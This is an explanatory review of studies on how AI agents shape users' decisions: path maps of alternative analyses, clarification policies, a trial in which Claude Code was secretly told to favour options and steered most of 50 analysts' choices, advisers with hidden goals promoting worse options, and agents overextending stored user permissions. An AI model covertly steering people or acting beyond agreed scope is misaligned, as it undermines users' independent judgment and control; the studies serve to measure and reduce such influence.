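After an agent finishes, an agentic path map shows the user alternative choices and their results. The researchers reviewed 56 papers on tools that display several options and identified eight decisions a designer has to make, including when to show the alternatives and how to draw them. They then ran an experiment on how many alternatives to show.

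They chose data analysis because statisticians already face this problem. An analyst has to decide how to define outliers, which other variables to account for and which statistical model to use. Different defensible decisions can reverse the result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many combinations of these decisions and compare the results.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. They considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether size affects which group of capuchin monkeys wins a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses whose results ran from negative to positive. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and a path map of several analyses for the other. The single analysis always had the lowest or the highest of the nine results. The path map showed either all nine or just the lowest,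 middle and highest, with the decisions behind each.

Participants gave their best estimate and a plausible range before they saw any results, and again afterward with the results hidden.

### Weight of advice

To measure how far a result pulled someone's estimate, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 10, sees a result of 30 and settles on 25. Their weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 15 / 20 = 0.75, so they moved three quarters of the way to the result. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it.

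The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 29, sees 30 and ends at 32 gets a weight of 3 for a small change of mind. The researchers removed values below −0.5 and above 1.5, although their preregistered analysis plan did not include this step. When participants saw several results, the researchers counted the one each participant moved toward as the advice.

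| With several analyses instead of one | Standardized effect | Change in original units |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result | −0.38 | −0.95 standard scores |
| Width of plausible range | 0.09 | 0.02 of the slider's length |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 | 138 seconds longer |
| Mental load from the material's complexity | 0.40 | 0.67 points out of 9 |
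| Mental load from the way it was presented | 0.31 | 0.41 points out of 9 |
| Productive effort to learn | 0.17 | 0.18 points out of 9 |

People who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme result and ended closer to the middle one. They also took over two minutes longer and found the task harder. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the first effect very large, using thresholds psychologists proposed for correlations. But the effects appear to be in standard deviations, for which 0.63 is conventionally medium and 0.38 is small to medium.

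The experiment probably shows the benefit at its largest, because when an agent shows only one result, that result will often be closer to the middle than these were and would then mislead people less. The three-path display also included the middle result, so some movement toward it is unsurprising. Neither question had a known right answer, so an estimate near the middle was not necessarily more accurate.

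The plausible ranges barely widened, though participants had just learned that defensible analyses disagreed even about the direction of an effect. They mostly moved their estimates and stayed about as sure as before, but some said in interviews that the results had made them less certain.

When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific variable or model to change, and ten others said they would change one without specifying which. One participant considered trying different approaches but was "not sure what exactly those would entail". This supports the case for path maps, because a display of the agent's steps helps only if the user can think of what else it might have done. The participants were novices, however, so testing whether expertise protects people from deferring to an agent requires a study of professional analysts.

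Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest showing a sample of about three paths, because showing nine brought smaller additional benefits. The data are too limited to confirm this. Showing nine paths instead of three changed the weight of advice by −0.20 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.74 to 0.34, so the extra paths might have helped as much as the first few did, or not at all.

The experiment shows that seeing alternatives weakens the influence of a single result, but not that people will then find the option that suits them. It did not test the aquarium problem, because participants had no private knowledge that made one analysis right for them and wrong for someone else. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, which would be a sensible way to choose a hotel room but is a poor way to answer a factual question about monkeys.

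The alternatives also came from human experts. An agent would have to find them itself, and anything it missed, such as residency, would not appear on the map. The researchers did not measure the resources needed to compute extra paths, which matter most when a path includes a purchase or a step the agent can't undo.

### What to show, at what level and through which sense

The two displays are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design space, a map of a designer's options, with three dimensions for communicating what an agent intends.

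Transparency level is how much the agent discloses. At the first level it shows its current state, at the second its goals and reasoning, and at the third its planned actions and their likely results. Task level can be operational (the immediate action), tactical (the next few steps) or strategic (the overall goal). Modality is the sense through which the user receives the message, such as sight, hearing or touch.

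| Example | Transparency level | Task level | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery drone beeps as it comes down in a yard | Current state | Operational | Hearing |
| A drilling robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when it is ready for the next joint step | Reasoning | Tactical | Touch |
| A car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with their times and costs | Future plans | Strategic | Sight |

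The scheme helps designers spot combinations they haven't tried, such as using touch to convey a long-term goal. Some of its categories are loose, though. Designers can use a vibration to signal to a worker that the robot is ready, but they can hardly use one to explain the robot's reasoning.

Li and colleagues advise designers to wait for a lull, when people have attention to spare, before showing messages about future plans. Sidecar does roughly this, but some participants in its study found it tiring to think more than one step ahead even when they had nothing else to do, which suggests a limit to the advice. Li and colleagues report no experiment, so nobody knows whether their scheme helps designers produce messages that people understand better.

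The scheme also doesn't treat timing separately, though it is the biggest difference between the two displays. Sidecar shows choices during the run, while a path map shows them at the end. Li and colleagues treat task level as the question of when to communicate, but a strategic choice can come up before, during or after a run.

### Asking first

One objection to both displays is that the agent could have asked the user instead. In the aquarium example, the teacher could have told it in seconds whether the students lived in the state.

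*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask the user for clarification when the expected value of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the expected value of acting now. If the user can correct the agent afterward, the value of acting now includes what the agent gains from the correction.

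In the teacher's case, suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the students are residents. The right tickets are worth 10 points, the wrong ones are worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1 point.

- If the agent asks, it gets the right tickets for a net value of 10 − 1 = 9.
- If it buys at once and the sale is final, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it should ask.
- If the teacher can exchange wrong tickets at a cost of 2 points, the expected value of buying at once is 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, so it should buy.

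The last figure assumes that the teacher notices the mistake in time. If the chance of that is *q*, buying at once is worth 7 + 2.4*q*, which is more than 9 only if *q* is above about 0.83. In the story, the teacher did not notice until the class reached the entrance. A path map could make acting first worthwhile by raising *q*, but only if it made mistakes very easy to notice.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program that follows the rule and tested it on ambiguous questions and household cooking tasks. In the cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. On the ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers. Language models simulated all the users and normally corrected any answer that didn't match the user's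 intent. Real people often miss such errors, so the results may overstate the benefit of acting first.

Delay can also make a correction less useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, that chance was 0.40 if the agent never got the information, 0.78 if it came a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths. If a user corrected such an agent only after seeing a path map, the agent would have to start again unless it had already worked out the right alternative.

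Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer. The score was 0.46 when the information came early, 0.36 when it came halfway through, and 0.33 when it never came. The groups of tasks were small. Gulati and colleagues also supplied the information automatically, so they did not measure how much time or effort a person would spend answering.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature before writing it, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. The assistant, Aporia, keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each one into tests for the code. Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, which mostly proposed a written plan, for another. Both tools ran on the same language model.

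Afterward the programmers described from memory what their software did, and the researchers compared each description with the code. One programmer, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open every paper's PDF. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules people described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Checking descriptions against code tests a mental model far more directly than asking people whether they understood the agent.

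In the Aporia study, reported workload did not differ significantly between the two assistants, whereas mental demand doubled with Sidecar. Questions may be easier to deal with than cards, but the studies had different baselines: without Aporia, users read a plan, while without Sidecar, they were free to do as they liked. Aporia's list and tests may also have contributed to its result, and the study did not separate their effects from those of the questions.

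Asking first works only if the questions are good. Four of the 14 programmers found some of Aporia's questions irrelevant. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. A question can also make a task fail. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. The agent had succeeded with the original request when it asked nothing.

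*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person whose agents are working on several tasks. Answering a question about one task takes time the person could spend on another, though the agent that asked can keep working while it waits.

For the teacher, being asked about residency is clearly better than having the surcharge explained later, provided the agent knows to ask. But the agent may not learn that residency affects the price until it reads the aquarium's website, after any opening questions. It could then stop and ask, flag its assumption on a card, or finish and show both prices. To choose between these options, a designer would need a study that gave the same people all three on the same task, and none of these studies did.

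## Whether experts notice an agent's preferences: a randomized trial with 50 analysts

In the path-map experiment, a single extreme result pulled novices toward it, but the experiment did not test whether trained analysts resist an agent's choices any better. Anthropic published a randomized trial on this in October 2026. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

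In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts analyze data with Claude Code and recommend a policy. The analysts all practiced causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. The researchers measured deferral, which means adopting an agent's choice when another was equally defensible.

### The farm program

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which runs a subsidized advisory service that about 40% of its members have chosen to join. The board has to decide whether to extend the service to everyone or discontinue it. It wants to see a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4% but does not define productivity.

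That left the analysts with four decisions about method. The options in the table come from Anthropic's diagram of the design, which Turner reproduces in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). The percentages come from a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Two defensible options | Analysts who chose what the agent favored |
|---|---|---|
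| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much productivity changed over time on enrolled farms and on other farms. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity and corrects statistically for other differences between them. In the other three decisions, the options measure slightly different things. For example, counting every farm equally shows the effect on a typical member, while giving large producers more weight shows the effect on the total harvest.

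According to 新智元, each decision could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The threshold was 3 to 4%, so an analyst could reach either recommendation without making a mistake.

### What the coin flip decided

For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip set which option the agent would favor. The researchers called this the agent's lean and put it in a system prompt, instructions that the user did not see. They told the agent to raise each decision when the analysis reached it and to argue for its side as strongly as the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide inconvenient results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. A fifth coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation.

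On the four decisions about method, analysts matched the agent's lean 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched it about half the time, because a coin flip set the lean regardless of what the analyst preferred.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also expressed this as a gap between two groups. Call one option A. Let *a* be the share of analysts who chose A when the agent favored A, and *b* the share who chose A when the agent favored the other option. The effect of the lean is *a* − *b*. Those who followed the agent make up *a* of the first group and 1 − *b* of the second, so with groups of equal size:

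share who followed = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 0.86

*a* − *b* = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

That is a gap of 72 percentage points, which is also the researchers' estimate (95% interval, 60 to 83). The gap doesn't depend on how popular option A was to begin with. Shares of 86% and 14% would give the same gap and follow rate as shares of 96% and 24%, which could occur if most analysts already liked A.

If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, then the agent's lean determined 72% of the choices. The remaining 28% would have gone the same way whatever the agent favored, and about half of those matched its lean by chance, which brings the total share of matching choices to 86%.

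### Measuring influence when no answer is correct

Research on overreliance usually counts how often people accept wrong advice from an AI system or reject right advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this method requires a correct answer. The four decisions in the farm task had no correct answer, so accuracy, precision and recall are undefined for them.

Analysts were randomly assigned an agent that favored either yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, so the two groups had, on average, the same skills, data and instructions. The agent's preference is therefore the only systematic explanation for any difference in their choices, and its effect can be detected without judging which group was right.

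When one option is best, researchers can count bad choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about matters such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three quarters of participants called those advisers helpful. In the farm trial, by contrast, a review that looks only for errors would find nothing, because neither choice was an error, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes.

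The coin flip gives only an average over many choices. It cannot identify which analysts deferred, since any one of them might have chosen yield per hectare anyway. It also requires researchers to control what the agent favors, which they can't do with records of ordinary use. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. It credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take. Even when a transcript shows that a user settled on an approach, it can't show what the user would have chosen if the agent had argued for a different one.

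### Analysts who had already taken a side

In 38 of the 200 decisions, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when the agent agreed. The reported gap was 53 points (p < 0.001). Those percentages would fit 12 switches out of 20 and 1 out of 18, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size is uncertain.

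Tamkin described one of these analysts on X. According to 新智元, the analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two decisions in the plan. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view first on 77% of the decisions, and that the researchers think many analysts had not yet formed their own. The article compares this to anchoring, in which a first number or proposal pulls later judgments toward it. On 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

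### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on what analysts told the board. When it favored a rollout, 54% of them recommended one, and when it favored discontinuing the service, 36% did. The estimated effect was 17 points, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). With only 50 analysts, the result is compatible with no effect and also with an effect of 30 points or more. The lean's estimated effect on whether analysts recommended a policy at odds with their own numbers was 23 points, which was also inconclusive (p = 0.110).

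The effect was probably weaker because an analyst who already had an estimate had little left to decide. A rollout was warranted if the gain was well above 4% but not if it was well below 3%. By then, the agent had already influenced the estimate through the four decisions about method. In an exploratory analysis that was not in the registered plan, the leans on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This fits the rest of the results and suggests that the board's decision depended heavily on coin flips that neither the board nor the analyst knew about.

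### What the analysts said afterward

Afterward, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over its alternative. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent, but they recalled most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's.

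Analysts' confidence didn't indicate whether they had followed the agent either. On a scale from 0 (a coin flip) to 100 (staking their professional reputation), those who had followed all of the agent's leans averaged 71, and those who had gone against it at least once averaged 73.

These figures are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may appear. The analysts were asked for their reasons, and people who give a reason seldom say where they heard it. An analyst who had learned about difference-in-differences from a textbook would probably not have mentioned the textbook. Also, only 52% of the analysts claimed the final recommendation as mostly theirs, and the agent had its smallest direct effect on that recommendation. Still, a manager who read only the explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had shaped the analysis. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking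 people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

None of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned position. They could read every argument it made, but they presumably took its recommendation as an honest reading of the data. More visibility would not have corrected this mistake about the agent's intention, because an agent assigned the opposite position would have sounded just as reasonable, and no analyst saw both.

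### Good arguments or saved effort

The analysts may simply have been persuaded. The agent made honest arguments for defensible options, and competent people change their minds when they hear good arguments. This explanation is consistent with how analysts reused the agent's arguments and how often they gave up a side they had already taken.

But someone who went along without much thought would probably have written similar explanations, because the agent's argument was the easiest reason to give when the questionnaire asked for one. Even if the agent persuaded the analysts, their choices would not be independent, because they would mostly have accepted the opposite case from an agent with the opposite lean. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute the agent's influence to its "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

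Alternatively, analysts may have saved their effort for things that seemed to matter more. If two methods are both acceptable, arguing with the agent takes time and has no obvious benefit. The farms were imaginary, so nobody would lose a subsidy. The 39% of decisions where analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives fit this explanation, and the reply from the analyst with the 40-minute plan reads more like giving in than being convinced.

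It is harder to argue that the choices were unimportant, since together they could move the estimate across the board's threshold. An analyst could still have believed they were, and would have had to run both versions to find out otherwise. A display of alternatives might have helped such an analyst.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or went along. A trial in which some agents picked an option without arguing for it would help separate the two. If analysts followed those agents just as often as agents that argued, the arguments could not be having much effect. The distinction matters less to the board, because a coin flip would have settled most of the analysis either way.

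### Registration, expertise and the agent's instructions

The researchers registered their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, but KIberblick reports that they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the measure that looks best once they have seen the results. The delay matters little for the 86% result, because counting matches with a coin flip leaves few choices and the effect is very large. It matters more for borderline results, such as the one for the final recommendation.

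The word "expert" also needs qualifying. All 50 had passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years of experience. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and they were new to farming. An agricultural economist might hold firmer views on how to measure productivity. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press account, reports that neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But a comparison within a group of 50 would detect only large differences.

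Claude Code is not normally told to defend one side of a question, and an agent without such orders might argue less and have less effect. But it would still have preferences, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers didn't assign it a lean. In ordinary use, then, the lean would not vary between analysts as it did in the trial. Several teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews. They suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

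### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The farm analysis could contain errors, such as faulty code or a misapplied method. Graders who did not know who had used the agent found serious flaws in 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%) and 6 of the 11 done without it (55%). Analysts with the agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90.

This comparison was not randomized. 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or motivation. With only 11 people, a standard 95% interval for their flaw rate runs from roughly 25% to 80%. The difference is large enough that the agent probably prevented some mistakes, but the trial does not show how many.

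If that is right, someone who evaluated the agent only for accuracy would have had good reason to recommend it, but would have missed its influence on the four decisions. An organization that kept people away from the agent to protect their independence could end up with more broken analyses.

### A task with a hidden error

However, agents do not reliably prevent serious flaws. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. Five were designers, five were product managers, five were software engineers and five were data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. A company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

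The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute label, for instance by treating certain patterns of work as signs of leaving. Without direction from the participant, the agent built this label from the same variables it then used to predict it, an error data scientists call label leakage. The resulting model had an accuracy of about 90% or more because it was recovering a rule the agent had just written, so the score was not evidence that it could predict who had left.

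Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of those models had the leak, and none of the 11 people noticed. These 11 included four of the six experts in the group, where expertise was based on participants' own ratings of their data-science skills and experience. In the farm trial, only 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws. The studies used different models, participants and time limits, and Ma and colleagues had picked a task on which the agent was known to fail, so neither figure is an estimate of how often agents produce flawed work in general.

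### What delegation cost

Ma and colleagues rated how much control each participant kept over the decisions, on a five-point scale from a fully autonomous agent to full human involvement. The more involved people were, the less of the task they completed (a rank correlation of −0.59) and the better they could answer questions about what they had built (0.73). One designer sent the agent just two prompts and got a complete notebook, but could not answer any questions about it. Another spent the session asking the agent to explain things and finished nothing.

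The results offer little support for the further claim in the paper's abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants who aimed at completion earned 52% of the available points for validity, and those who aimed at understanding earned 62%. The gap between people with high and low understanding was similar (62% against 51%) and not statistically significant. People who worked slowly also had fewer chances to make mistakes, because someone who never trained a model could not have a data leak in it.

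Delegation was only one reason people missed errors. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis that reported correlations close to zero but described them as meaningfully negative, and none of them caught the mistake.

As in the farm trial, people's own accounts of their behavior were unreliable. Before the session, participants used the same five-point scale to rate how involved they usually were when working with an agent. The 12 novices rated themselves 1.08 points more involved, on average, than the researchers then observed. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it, while the eight experts were close to accurate on average. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between familiar and unfamiliar work, because the ratings described participants' usual jobs. Participants who said they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating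 to it were more confident in their results (0.68), but those results were no more complete or valid than anyone else's.

One data scientist answered every question about his own work correctly but completed only an eighth of the task. When asked what he would do with more time, he described building a mental map, which he said helps people come up with ideas. He warned, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." Forming a view before consulting the agent is close to what the farm trial's researchers recommend. It may not be enough, because analysts in that trial who had stated a view first still usually gave it up when the agent disagreed.

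## Setting and revising limits over two days: the DoubleAgents study

The analysts in the farm trial worked with their agent once, so they could not set new terms for it the next day. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied DoubleAgents, a research prototype that schedules speakers for an academic seminar by email. People used it on two consecutive days, and their corrections from the first day carried over to the second.

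Most of this work is negotiation. An organizer may need 8 to 12 outside speakers a term. The speakers are doing a favor, so the organizer can't just send them a booking link. Some reply only after several reminders, and others give vague answers or cancel. A clumsy email can harm a relationship the organizer cares about. In the lab study, language models played the speakers based on short descriptions, such as a busy professor who usually needs three follow-up emails before replying.

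DoubleAgents has three main parts:

- A coordination agent summarizes progress each simulated day, proposes a plan with a short reason, and drafts the emails. The user can approve, edit or regenerate its proposals.
- A dashboard shows which dates are filled, who has yet to answer, and every message to and from each speaker.
- A set of policies (rules in plain language) and email templates stores how the user wants things done. The researchers supplied six starting policies. One is to follow up every two working days, and another gives faculty priority over students. Users can change or delete any of them.

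### One request to speak over Zoom

In one of the paper's examples, the agent proposes inviting a simulated speaker, Prof. Lucy Tran, and the organizer approves the email. She replies that she can't attend in person and asks to speak over Zoom. No policy covers remote talks, so the system flags the message and asks whether to offer Zoom or insist on a visit. The organizer answers that they prefer her to come in person because the audience may be large.

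The agent uses this answer to write to Tran. The system also turns it into a new policy that remote participation is not preferred. If another speaker later asks to join over Zoom, the agent can use this policy to propose a reply without first asking the organizer what to do.

People who read about failed camera sales also discovered their rules by seeing an agent get into difficulty, but they had no agent to give those rules to. In the DoubleAgents study, the list of policies records the renegotiation, and both the user and a researcher can read it.

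However, the new policy is broader than the answer it came from. The organizer was talking about one professor and gave a reason, but the policy leaves out both, so a student expecting an audience of ten could get the same refusal.

DoubleAgents also learns from edits. If a user changes "Best regards" to "Thanks", a language model records the change and when it happened, under the instruction "Do not infer motives." This avoids storing a wrong guess, but the model that drafts later emails then has to infer from the record whether the user wanted to be informal with everyone or only with that speaker.

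The system relies on language models to judge which policies apply and which messages no policy covers. On 30 situations from the user study, the best method of selecting policies had an F1 score of 0.70, a measure that combines precision and recall. The correct answers were the policies that users had approved during the study, so a policy approved without much thought would still count as correct. On 100 test messages, the best method of flagging those that no policy covers was right 93% of the time. That figure does not separate needless questions from missed ones, and the missed ones matter more to a user who relies on being asked.

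### Two sessions and three questionnaires

Ten people each took part for about two and a half hours, with half an hour of preparation on the first day and an hour-long session on each of the two days. In each session, they spent 40 minutes scheduling four simulated speakers for four dates, and the speakers were new on the second day. Before the second session, a researcher made sure that the system had kept the participant's policies and edits.

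Participants rated their comfort with automating this kind of work before the first session and after each session. After each session, they also completed a second questionnaire about DoubleAgents itself. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | First measured | First score | After second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with AI doing the planning | Before first session | About 5 | About 6.5 |
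| Comfort with AI drafting emails | Before first session | About 5.7 | Nearly 6.8 |
| Comfort with AI drafting and sending emails | Before first session | About 3 | About 4.3 |
| Reliance on DoubleAgents | After first session | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| Policies and templates reflected the user's values | After first session | 5.50 | 6.12 |
| Effort | After first session | 3.20 | 1.88 |

The rise in reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the fall in effort narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.054). Long and colleagues also call some of the changes in comfort marginally significant, meaning that p was below 0.1. They tested 12 comfort ratings, so we would expect about one to fall below 0.1 by chance even if nobody's comfort had changed.

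The interviews suggest some reasons for these numbers. One participant edited fewer emails on the second day because the drafts now used the participant's own greetings and phrasing. Another found that the message history matched what the agent had told them, and planned to check that history the next day instead of reading every reply in the chat. A third said they would intervene more at first, then let the agent act more freely if it kept getting things right.

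### What participants kept for themselves

Even after two days, participants were much less comfortable with the agent sending emails than with it drafting them. The students who used OpenClaw had made a similar distinction when they asked for a preview.

Participants became more comfortable letting the agent send first invitations, which are fairly formulaic. Their comfort did not change significantly for clarification emails, in which the agent has to notice that a reply is ambiguous, work out what is missing and ask for it, though with only ten people the study could easily have missed a small change. One participant wanted to check these emails because they usually fall outside the plan and the policies, which suggests that a longer list of rules would not have helped much.

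Participants also valued being asked when the agent was unsure. One called this flagging "one of the most important features of the system" and had come to trust it enough to skim the rest. Another had skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled until a flag showed that it wasn't.

Skimming is reasonable only if the flags are reliable, and they cover only some of what can go wrong. The detector checks for unusual situations and treats routine scheduling as clear, so it may not flag the agent for following a policy the user no longer wants.

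### Three meanings of a correction

Suppose Prof. A has not replied for two working days. The agent follows its policy and proposes a reminder, and the organizer deletes it. The deletion could mean at least three things.

| What the organizer means | Possible reason | What the agent should change |
|---|---|---|
| This action was wrong | Prof. A has just promised in person to answer by Friday | This reminder only |
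| The agent misunderstood the goal | The organizer would rather leave a date empty than annoy a famous guest | How it weighs filling dates against keeping guests happy |
| The rule has changed | Several speakers have complained, so the organizer now wants to wait a week | The reminder policy for everyone |

If the agent mistakes the first meaning for the third, it stops reminding people who need reminders, and dates stay empty. If it mistakes the third for the first, it keeps sending reminders the organizer no longer wants. If it misses the second, it might wait longer before each reminder but still press Prof. A to accept an inconvenient date.

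The same confusion can extend an agent's authority. An organizer who says "just send it" about one confirmation may just be in a hurry that afternoon. If the agent stores the instruction as a rule, it will send later confirmations without review, and the organizer may find out only from a speaker's reply.

Bansal and colleagues likewise separate poor planning from wrong assumptions about what the user wants, and note that the user's tastes may have changed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, has a scheme for labeling user feedback that distinguishes faulty work in the right direction from work in the wrong direction. If the user says "I was wrong earlier", the scheme does not label this a misunderstanding by the agent.

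People's words do not always make clear which meaning applies. *LiveAsset* (2026) notes that a correction can identify a discrepancy without stating the result the user wants. In one of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, a user asked for a change to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, which told the agent that its action was wrong but not how it had misread the request.

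Users may also be working out what they want. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web agent. Some stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck. Others stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent going against it. In those cases the agent had misunderstood the goal, but it could not have learned the preference from the request.

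DoubleAgents handles a correction differently depending partly on where the user makes it. It turns the user's answer to a flag into a policy, even if the user meant the answer for only one speaker. It saves an edit as a note that doesn't include the reason for the change. Users can fix a policy by hand, but they first have to notice that it is too broad.

A changed rule is especially hard to detect by asking in advance. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) models an agent that asks questions when the right action is ambiguous and receives corrections after it acts wrongly. An outdated preference can make a situation look unambiguous, so the agent does not ask and learns of the change only when it is corrected. The same problem arises in DoubleAgents, because the old reminder policy still applies when Prof. A does not reply.

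### What a stored rule has to record

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents keep track of such agreements over months of simulated conversation. When a user had replaced an earlier arrangement, agents with the full history acted correctly in 74% of cases. Agents that relied on a memory system, which stores extracts or summaries, did so in 40% to 59% of cases across the four systems tested.

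The agents also had trouble with limits. In one case, a user accepted a proposal to turn on video "for calls with Leah only". Three of four agents later also set up a video call with the user's editor, even though they had access to the whole conversation. In another case, an assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. One memory system stored the suggestion as the user's preference, and all four agents later relied on it to buy an audiobook.

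Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words support it. Fixed rules checked the ledger before any consequential action. The researchers counted the matched pairs in which an agent acted on a proposal the user had accepted and asked first when the user had ignored the same proposal. With the full history available, this rose from 6% to 56% of pairs for one model and from 13% to 49% for another. The conversations were synthetic. Human judges agreed with the actions labeled correct in the benchmark 88% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion.

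An agent with a good record of a user's preferences may still not follow them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 29 preferences from real corrections of coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. The models did so 32% of the time without any stored rules, 55% with all the rules in view, and 70% when each rule specified where it applied and software checked the agent's work against it. The paper's own system leaves instructions for a single task out of its permanent rules and does not activate a correction whose meaning or scope is unclear. This should make it less likely that one deleted reminder becomes a policy, though the user may have to repeat a correction that was meant to last.

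### Understanding or familiarity

The DoubleAgents study ran over two days, so it could show whether someone edited fewer drafts on the second day because of their corrections on the first, or relaxed a check they had made the day before. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) studied how people brief an AI on long tasks at only one point in time, so it could not show whether their strict instructions were a lasting preference or would soften with trust. The second day of the DoubleAgents study gives some evidence that people do loosen control.

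The study does not show why participants became more comfortable. They may have learned what the agent would do, or simply become used to it. They had also practiced the task, and the stored policies may have made the second day easier. The first comfort rating came before anyone had used DoubleAgents, so the overall rise is partly a comparison between their idea of AI in general and a system they had just tried. The study had no comparison group using a version that forgot users' corrections.

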